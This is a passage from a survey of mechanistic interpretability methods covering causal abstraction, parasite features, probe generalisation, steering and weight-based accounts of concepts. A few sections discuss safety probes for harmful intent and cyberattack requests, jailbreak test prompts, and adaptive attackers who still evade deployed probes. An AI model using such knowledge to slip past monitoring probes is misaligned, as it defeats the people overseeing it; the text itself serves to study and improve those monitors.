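Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't depend on null spaces or dormant directions. They define a parasite feature as one that DAS creates by joining two directions that the network processes independently. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and the other is a steering direction, which changes the output. Both may be active in ordinary use.

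Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Intervening on a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number makes gender appear to determine number. Swapping the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can turn "is" into "are".

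They prove that this can happen whenever the alignment map may be any invertible linear function. For such a map, swapping one coordinate gives

h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ q

where r is the direction along which the swap reads the difference and q is the direction along which it writes it. A rotation forces r and q to be the same. A general linear map allows them to differ, so it can read a small difference in one property and write a large change in another. The proof requires that the two directions are not parallel and that

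gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

Once the data are centred, δ_disc is how far each group of inputs lies from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and spread is the largest difference within a group. Along the steering direction, δ_steer is the value at which the output flips, gap is the smallest distance between any activation and that threshold, and max is the largest activation. The condition ensures that there is a degree of amplification that flips the output when the base and source belong to different groups but not when they belong to the same group.

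A rotation can't amplify anything, so the corresponding theorem for rotations needs a stronger condition, δ_disc > max + δ_steer, as well as a limit on the variation within each group. The diamond robot meets both. Its u lies 0.5 from the midpoint for diamonds and stones alike, w needs to change by only 0.25 to flip the robot's decision, and w is always zero in the data. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which by the paper's own definitions pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them, as in (u + w)/√2, gives the intended result.)

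In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues mainly used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, this map made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The result seems to pose little practical threat, because the model doesn't ordinarily write "are" after "the woman", which contradicts the hypothesis that gender controls the verb. The researchers agree that a feature nobody would propose is harmless.

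Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. It might do this by tracking whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and require a carry. If so, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which is zero, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in an earlier benchmark. The more flexible map found one that passed the test, and this result could easily have been reported as a discovery.

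As a check, the researchers trained new maps in which the carry had to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition would add 7 to the answer because of a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this variable. The researchers also deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at 99.1% on average.

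The small drop is weaker evidence than the absurd targets, since networks can compensate for ablations. A third check was where the original activations lay in the two-dimensional subspace. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. In a control experiment on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. These results count against the variable that the map found, but the model may still encode the carry in another way.

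The evidence against rotations is mostly theoretical. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations made gender control verb number about as well as the more flexible map did, but the researchers leave open whether this was because the rotations had found parasites. The definition depends on whether a network processes two directions independently, and the paper gives sufficient conditions for this but no exact definition. A researcher who doesn't already know how the network works may find it hard to tell a parasite from a real but surprising mechanism.

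### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Some concepts may not be encoded as a direction. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position, so no rotation would separate the symbol from its position. Non-linear alignment maps are an obvious remedy, and the definition of causal abstraction permits them.

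Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this makes the standard empty. If φ can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm there is a map under which the network passes every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

- Countable inputs: one could list all possible inputs one after another, as one can with finite texts.
- Injectivity: at every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
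- Surjectivity: at every layer, each possible output results from at least one activation.
- Matching order: the network is large enough to compute the algorithm's variables in the right sequence.
- Competence: the network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy injectivity at random initialisation if one ignores rounding. Surjectivity can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. Competence restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. For the network that adds three numbers, the theorem would cover both adding the first two numbers first and adding the last two first, the hypotheses that the interchange test was supposed to distinguish.

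Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each activation belongs to only one input, so the map can be used to look up the inputs behind a swap and the answer the algorithm would give. Since every output has some activation that produces it, the inverse map can always return an activation that produces that answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, because such a map requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

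The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, recording whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA.

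IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, at all sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing about names or English, so the alignment map must have supplied the solution. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, yet the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage.

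A second experiment used a small network trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that information about whether each pair matched was easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. But even the non-linear map couldn't fit every algorithm. One that copied the first object scored about 50% with all the maps, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

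They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, flexible maps can find algorithms that the network doesn't use, and there is no principled way to choose a complexity in between. The same debate arose earlier over probes. Running DAS on a network with random weights serves a similar purpose to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and a high IIA there is a clear sign that the map can find algorithms the network doesn't use.

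Linear maps did better on this control. In the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear encoding. The linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

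### Does generalisation solve the problem?

In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement all sorts of computations. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind. They regard causal abstraction under some alignment map as necessary for a system to implement an algorithm, and are inclined to think it is also sufficient.

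They use two circuits for hierarchical equality to illustrate the discomfort this causes. The first computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and then compares them. The second computes B₁ and, separately, computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four objects, without ever computing B₂. But one can define a new variable that is 1 when B₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and this variable always equals B₂. Under this translation, the first circuit is a causal abstraction of the second, although many people would deny that the second circuit ever checks the second pair on its own.

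Geiger and colleagues point out that even such a contrived translation is useful. It specifies how to control the system in terms people understand, and it lets someone change one variable while leaving the others alone. On a common philosophical account, a causal explanation should do this. They find it hard to see what more anyone could demand if the only aim is to explain one precisely defined mapping from inputs to outputs.

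Researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and they usually want an explanation that also predicts what it will do elsewhere. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares two judgements of sameness, the same method should work with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the original explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an alignment map should pick out variables native to how the system works, so that new inputs lead to the right values of the same variables. They suggest this may be a reason to prefer linear maps.

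They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies within a range might receive the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The experiments with names also fit the argument. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested an alignment map on sentences with names that had not occurred in its training, the IIA was low, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general method for finding the right one.

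This is a reasonable reply to the theorem. Geiger and colleagues accept the result and agree that causal abstraction alone doesn't meet every explanatory aim. Their added requirement will rule out many of the contrived maps, but they don't say exactly when a variable is native to a system or how different the new inputs must be from the old ones.

The second gap matters because parasite features can also generalise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant", so that the topic of the sentence (entertainment or food) would control whether Llama-3.1-8B labelled its sentiment positive or negative. They tested the map with nouns and adjectives absent from training, such as "concert", "breakfast" and "boring". On average, swapping the topic still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other, so testing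 on new words was not enough to reveal the parasite feature. Similarly, (u + w)/√2 would keep its perfect score on any number of new diamonds and stones, and would fail only on an object for which u and d differ.

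## Holding up on inputs of a new kind

On the diamond robot's data so far, the entry d predicts every pick-up, has a necessity and sufficiency of 1, and reaches an IIA of 100%. Suppose we now learn that an earlier layer computes d by checking whether an object is hard and glittering. Cubic zirconia, an imitation of diamond, is both, so it sets d to 1 and the robot picks it up. The entry d therefore passed every earlier test even though it encodes "hard and glittering" rather than "diamond".

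The standard of generalisation is meant to catch such cases. Let m_P be the score of a readout, an intervention or a causal match on the original distribution of inputs P, and let m_Q be its score on a new distribution Q. The finding generalises to Q if

m_P − m_Q ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. This condition means little until someone specifies Q, because inputs can be new in different ways:

- Change of setting: the topic, language, format or length of the inputs changes, but the concept and its correlates still occur together. An example is the same diamonds and stones under a different lamp.
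- Split: the concept occurs without one of its correlates, or the correlate without the concept, as with cubic zirconia.
- Change of model: further training alters the network's weights, so even familiar inputs produce new activations.

Only a split can settle what d encodes. As long as "diamond" and "hard and glittering" pick out the same objects, both hypotheses predict the same value of d for every object under every lamp. The ratio

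P(result | d encodes diamonds) / P(result | d encodes "hard and glittering")

is then 1 for any result, so no amount of such data favours either hypothesis.

| Object | Hard | Glitters | d | g | Picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Broken glass | no | yes | 0 | 1 | no |
| Cubic zirconia | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rough diamond | yes | no | 0 | 0 | no |

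A researcher who suspects that d tracks glitter would test it on broken glass. If the robot leaves the glass alone, that rules out glitter but doesn't show that d encodes diamonds, because d could still track "hard and glittering". To rule that out, the researcher would need to test d on cubic zirconia or on a rough diamond that doesn't glitter.

Adding a few such objects to a large sample isn't enough. With one diamond, one cubic zirconia and eight ordinary stones, d still detects diamonds with an AUROC of 0.94, even though its AUROC is only 0.5 on diamonds and cubic zirconia alone.

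The interventions still work on the new objects. Setting d to 0 makes the robot leave the cubic zirconia, and setting it to 1 makes the robot pick up any stone. But the match with a causal model whose variable is "diamond" fails. In the sample of ten, one source in ten is cubic zirconia, so the IIA falls to 90%. Renaming the variable "hard and glittering" brings the IIA back to 100%, so the researcher had found the right vehicle but was wrong about its content.

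### Truth and negation

Several research groups have reported truth directions, which separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" might detect truth, or it might detect only whether the city and the country belong together. Testing the probe on negated sentences can show which it detects, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together.

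In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new plain statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. We would expect this from probes that detect whether the city and the country belong together. The probes from the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

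To find out why, the researchers compared two directions. The reversing direction separates true from false statements, but its sign flips when the sentence contains "not". The general direction tracks truth in both kinds of sentence. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. An earlier group had studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues think this group had observed a transitional stage in the model's computation.

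In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same split on eight models and six topics, including inventors and chemical symbols. For each topic, they trained four types of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
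| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

Transfer here only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures were due to the models and not the probes. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. But they tested only one layer per model, and for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the failures might therefore disappear a few layers later.

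Other changes of task also limit how far truth directions transfer. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list of five are in Germany, and equations with up to three operations. Truth became linearly readable much later in the network for these statements than for simple facts, and transfer got considerably worse when a statement took several steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the probes' directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

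The probe's poor results on arithmetic have two possible explanations. The model may encode the correctness of equations along a different direction from the truth of factual statements. Or it may use the same direction but add wrongly, so that what it encodes doesn't match the labels, which record whether each equation is actually correct. To tell these explanations apart, one could test the probe only on equations that the model can solve.

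### Harmful intent in new disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment testing whether SAEs help probes for harmful intent to generalise. They reasoned that a probe can learn the true signal, noise (patterns that occur only in its training examples) and spurious correlations (patterns that hold in all data of the same kind but not elsewhere). Enough data removes the noise. They expected a probe that used only a few interpretable SAE entries to ignore spurious correlations better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

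They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The test prompts used different jailbreaks from the training prompts.

The researchers also separated harmful intent from harmful wording. In some training prompts, the user quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. In the new test prompts, the user instead asked the model to repeat the request in capital letters or find synonyms for its key words. The text still contains the harmful request, but the user isn't asking the model to carry it out.

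The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones, so it seems to have learned more than harmful vocabulary. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. A probe that combined about 20 entries worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

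The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new prompts, so the information that the SAE failed to reconstruct mattered mainly on new prompts.

The linear probe also succeeded partly because the researchers prepared the data carefully. In an early version, one of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. They presume that the linear probe would otherwise have learned these differences too and transferred less well.

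### When a change of format turns out to be a split

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simple baselines on a much wider range of concepts. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the emotion in a tweet. When they added SAE probes to the usual methods and chose the best method on validation data, performance was slightly worse on average than with the usual methods alone.

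For eight of the tasks, they also tested the probes on 300 examples of a new kind. They translated some texts, altered the spelling of names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used extreme versions of two standard language tests. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, generally transferred better than the SAE probe.

The SAE probes may have done worse on the new examples because they relied on irrelevant entries, or because the relevant entries themselves did not transfer. To test the first explanation, the researchers had a language model rank the entries by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. On two tasks, this improved the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the probes had lost on the new examples.

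A task about living rooms supported the other explanation. The probe had to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and one SAE entry, described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the entry responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so it had encoded something closer to the English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

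Changing the language here separated the concept from its usual wording, even though it seems to change only the setting. So whether a new topic or format is harmless depends on what the encoding responds to, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that such evaluations used clean labels and little distribution shift, and may therefore underestimate how well SAEs work in practice. Most of the 113 tasks did involve no shift, but the eight that did, and the jailbreak experiment, are where SAEs were supposed to have an advantage. Still, neither study shows that a better SAE would fail. An SAE may also be less stable than the network it reads. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to an input can alter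 an SAE's readings while barely affecting the model's activations.

A readout can also fail on new inputs although the direction it uses is still informative. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is the way a simple probe combines its scores for individual tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. It takes their average,

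(1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

where n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation at token j and w is the probe's direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful token scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with ten harmful and ten harmless tokens averages 2, and the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear in a 2,000-token document, the average falls to −0.97 and the probe misses them, although each token's score is unchanged. One of the new designs by Kramár and colleagues uses the highest score, which is 5 in both cases, instead of the average.

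The new designs improved results on long prompts without training on them, which would have cost more than ten times as much. But the designs did not handle every other kind of shift, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation also requires varied training data. They further improved accuracy by passing cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model. Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

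### Steering on new prompts

Interventions need to be tested separately on new kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and others as evidence that steering along a probe's direction can fail to change behaviour reliably even when the probe is accurate. They also cite studies in which steering became badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and in which edits to a model's stored facts stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

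Average effects can hide such failures even on the original inputs. Suppose steering raises the probability of an honest answer by 30 percentage points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on another 40. The average effect is a 10-point increase, but steering makes the model less honest on 40% of the prompts. If the new setting contains more prompts of the second kind, the average effect could become negative without any change in the model. Researchers should therefore report how the effect varies between prompts and how often it has the wrong sign.

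Steering is still not always reliable in later work. For example, the NLA edit that steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards odd numbers had no reproducible effect in the public version of the model.

Steering can also transfer perfectly when the direction's label is wrong, as with d, which encodes "hard and glittering". Joshi and colleagues want evidence that steering transfers to other distributions and affects little else before accepting that a direction corresponds to a concept in the model's own computation. Ideally, interventions on the direction should also combine with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

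### Further training

Companies often continue to train a model after somebody has studied it, and a direction that worked in the old version may not work in the new one. Suppose further training changes the robot's rule, so that it picks up an object when u + 2w exceeds 0.5. On the original data, the robot behaves as before, because u and d are always equal there. A readout of d still predicts every pick-up, but setting d to 0 on a diamond no longer has any effect.

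Researchers have to check the readout and the intervention separately. They can apply the old direction to the new model without refitting it, fit a new direction for comparison, and repeat the intervention with both. If the old readout fails and the new one works, the model now encodes the concept along a different direction. If the old readout works but the old intervention doesn't, the model may have stopped using that direction.

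Comparisons between base and chat models provide only indirect evidence about whether a direction survives chat training. Bao and colleagues found that truth probes transferred to negated statements on similar numbers of topics in both versions of a model. Because they trained new probes for each version, their results show that chat training did not destroy the information, but they don't show whether the direction stayed the same.

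Smith and colleagues come closer to testing this. They took SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma model and trained them further on activations from the chat model. In some variants, the resulting dictionary entries had slightly better descriptions than when the researchers started from SAEs for the chat model itself. This suggests that much of the dictionary remains useful after chat training. But the further training could also have adjusted the dictionary to match any directions that had moved.

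### Stating where a claim applies

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which their claims should hold, since no encoding has passed every possible test of transfer. They borrow the concept of transportability from Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim. A causal effect found in one setting is transportable to another if we can justify applying it there, given the known differences between the two. If someone finds a direction that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts, they need a reason to expect the same effect on other prompts, in other models or after deployment.

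Joshi and colleagues provide a checklist for this purpose. Among other things, researchers should state what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim applies "(and not beyond)". For the robot, an honest entry might read:

- Measured: how well d separates diamonds from other objects, and how often setting d changes what the robot picks up.
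- Alternatives not ruled out: d may encode "hard and glittering".
- Varied: the lighting and the size of the stones.
- Applies to: collections in which all diamonds glitter and there are no imitations.

Cubic zirconia would not refute this claim. It would only show that the claim was right to exclude imitations.

Joshi and colleagues believe causal theory can also help predict where a method will fail. In one of their examples, a method learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the data provide no way to separate them, so we can expect the method to fail on texts where only one changes. They similarly attribute the poor transfer of SAE probes to training data that did not determine which features should generalise.

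This explanation fits the living-room entry, because nothing in the English sentences required separating the room from its English name. But Kantamneni and colleagues observed the failure before anyone offered this explanation. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting such failures remains future work. Their approach also works only if the researcher notices that two properties vary together.

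### Can a finite set of tests be enough?

This standard can arguably never be met, because researchers can test only finitely many inputs, and infinitely many hypotheses will agree on all of them. If d passed the test with cubic zirconia, it might still fail on moissanite, another imitation, or on a diamond in an untested colour. Joshi and colleagues accept the general point, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and describe it as a feature of all inference from finite evidence.

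The objection applies to any inference from finitely many measurements, including those a jeweller makes when testing a stone. The jeweller can choose tests that known imitations would fail, and researchers can likewise choose tests that distinguish a concept from its known correlates.

A single test can rule out many hypotheses about what d encodes. Suppose a researcher lists 20 properties that usually accompany diamonds. There are over a million ways to choose some of them, but one fake diamond with all 20 properties can test them all. If d encoded "hard", "hard and glittering", or any other combination of the listed properties built with "and" and "or", the fake would set d to 1. If d is 0, all these hypotheses are wrong. However, such a good fake is hard to make. Negated statements provide a similar test for truth, since they reverse the connection between a statement's truth and whether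 its parts belong together.

The reply is weaker for correlates that nobody has listed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one SAE entry could distinguish human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers made the same discovery with a standard linear probe by looking at which pieces of ordinary text activated it most strongly. Methods like these can extend the list of correlates, even if the probes do not transfer well.

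Testing known correlates also offers less protection when a person or an optimiser is searching for inputs on which the encoding fails. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes for long prompts and trained them on varied data, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

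## Explaining how the rest of the network uses the concept

All the tests so far involve running a network on inputs or edits that somebody chose. The weights provide another kind of evidence, because they stay the same for every input, including inputs that nobody has thought of. The standard of downstream use asks for an account of the encoding that researchers can check against the weights. The account has three parts:

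- Readers: which later components take the encoding as input.
- Function: what each of these components computes from it.
- Route: how the results reach the network's behaviour.

If a component reads a layer directly, finding out whether it reads a direction takes only arithmetic. Suppose the component multiplies the entries of the activation by a list of weights k and adds up the results. Moving the activation a distance α along a direction v then changes the component's input by

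α(k · v)

If k · v is zero, the component can't read v directly on any input. Indirect readers are harder to find, because other layers transform the encoding before it reaches them.

### Reading the robot's weights

The pick-up rule is the only part of the diamond robot that uses the entries. An entry helps the rule distinguish diamonds from stones only if it has a nonzero weight in the rule and its value differs between the two.

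| Entry | Weight in the rule | Diamond minus stone, in the data | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weights therefore distinguish d from g and u, which no probe could do on this data.

They also show that the robot will pick up any object for which w exceeds 0.25. No probe, dictionary or ablation would reveal this on the original data, where w is always zero. Setting w to 1 would reveal it, but a researcher would first have to think of trying a value that the robot had never produced. A real network has too many such values and combinations to try them all. The weights leading into w can also show what would activate it. Suppose no object in the data had a price tag, but these weights show that w responds to price tags. The researcher can then predict that the robot will pick up any stone with a price tag.

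The account has to be complete. For example, the misleading direction v = (u + w)/√2 has weight √2 in the rule, and its value differs by 1/√2 between diamonds and stones, so it seems to contribute 1 to the sum, just like d. An account that covered only v would miss the perpendicular direction (u − w)/√2, which contributes −1 and cancels v's contribution.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

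Since single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons in the layers that process information at each word. As in an SAE, only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The features don't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers added error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between words, and held the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model.

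They used this to compute an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes, so both explanations are partly right.

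A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about downstream use because it shows that later components produce the capital of whichever state is represented. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger edit.

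Some of the other checks were weaker than they look, because the editing technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Since they took the attention patterns as given, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". It applies to only one prompt, because the error nodes and attention patterns change with each prompt.

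### A network that plans

Researchers have come closer to a general account with a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error, with a reward for solving the puzzle and a small penalty for each step.

On the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI described early work on this network by Thomas Bush and others. Linear probes could predict its moves many steps ahead. When the researchers wrote a new plan into the network's internal state, the network carried it out. This showed that the plan affects behaviour, but it didn't show how the network makes the plan or turns it into moves.

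*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) answers much of this question. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Manual inspection showed that 59 of them, the path channels, store the plan. For example, if a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from that square.

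The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. Weights that respond to the image of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weights for continuing straight are larger than weights for turning, so the network prefers to turn only when it can't go straight on.
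3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. The same weights carry these values back along the path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. Further channels extract the next move from the plan and pass it to the part of the network that chooses the action.

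This account identifies which parts of the network read the concept, what they do with it, and how that affects behaviour. Experiments support several of its steps. Erasing the path channels' memory between moves lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased. Removing the weights through which two directions suppress each other left both plans active, as expected from step 4.

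Taufeeque and colleagues also changed channels to make the network take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for boxes, compared with 82.5% for a probe. With the channels for the player's movement, it worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The most impressive test used a 40 × 40 board. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 should help longer paths persist, and with this change the network solved the larger puzzle. A single puzzle is limited evidence, but it counts for more because the researchers derived the edit from their account of the weights. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Their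 account is partial because they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

### Concepts that a model can report

Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead asked which encodings a model can use when it reports what it is thinking. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

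Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Applying the model's usual output step to J_ℓh gives a score for every word. A high score for "soccer" means that, averaged over many contexts, this activation makes the model more likely to output "soccer" now or later. The lens therefore defines an encoding by its effects on the model's output, rather than by its correlations as a probe does.

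In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Its answer was "soccer", but changed to "rugby" when they swapped the activation's components along the directions for the two words. In another, they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model said "lightning" only when its answer reached the point of naming the thought. The encoding's effect therefore depended on the computation that followed.

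The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the best approximation using 16 of the lens directions and the remainder. The approximation contained only 6–7% of the variance. The table shows how often an exchange put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers when the edits were of equal size.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
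| The part of the concept within the lens directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The remaining 5% disappeared when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. An encoding could therefore capture over 90% of the variance in a concept's representation and miss nearly everything the model uses to report it. Some of this gap is built into the method, because the lens selects directions that affect the model's words, but the gap didn't have to be this large.

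The other part of the representation may have different uses. When the model continued a passage that called for an adjective, it chose one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. The model used the property in both tasks, but only the second required a form that it could put into words. So an explanation needs to say what a network uses a concept for, not just that it uses it.

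Gurnee and colleagues also report that the lens directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, as one would expect if many components read them. This evidence is about lens directions in general, and it doesn't identify which components read "soccer" or what each computes from it.

### The giraffe that no layer uses

Finding a direction for a concept may not be enough to understand how a model encodes it, even if that direction controls behaviour. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment that shows why. In it, a network draws animals on request. The first 30 layers process the request and summarise it in 50 numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next 30 layers draw the animal from these numbers, using only geometry and never using "giraffe" as a unit.

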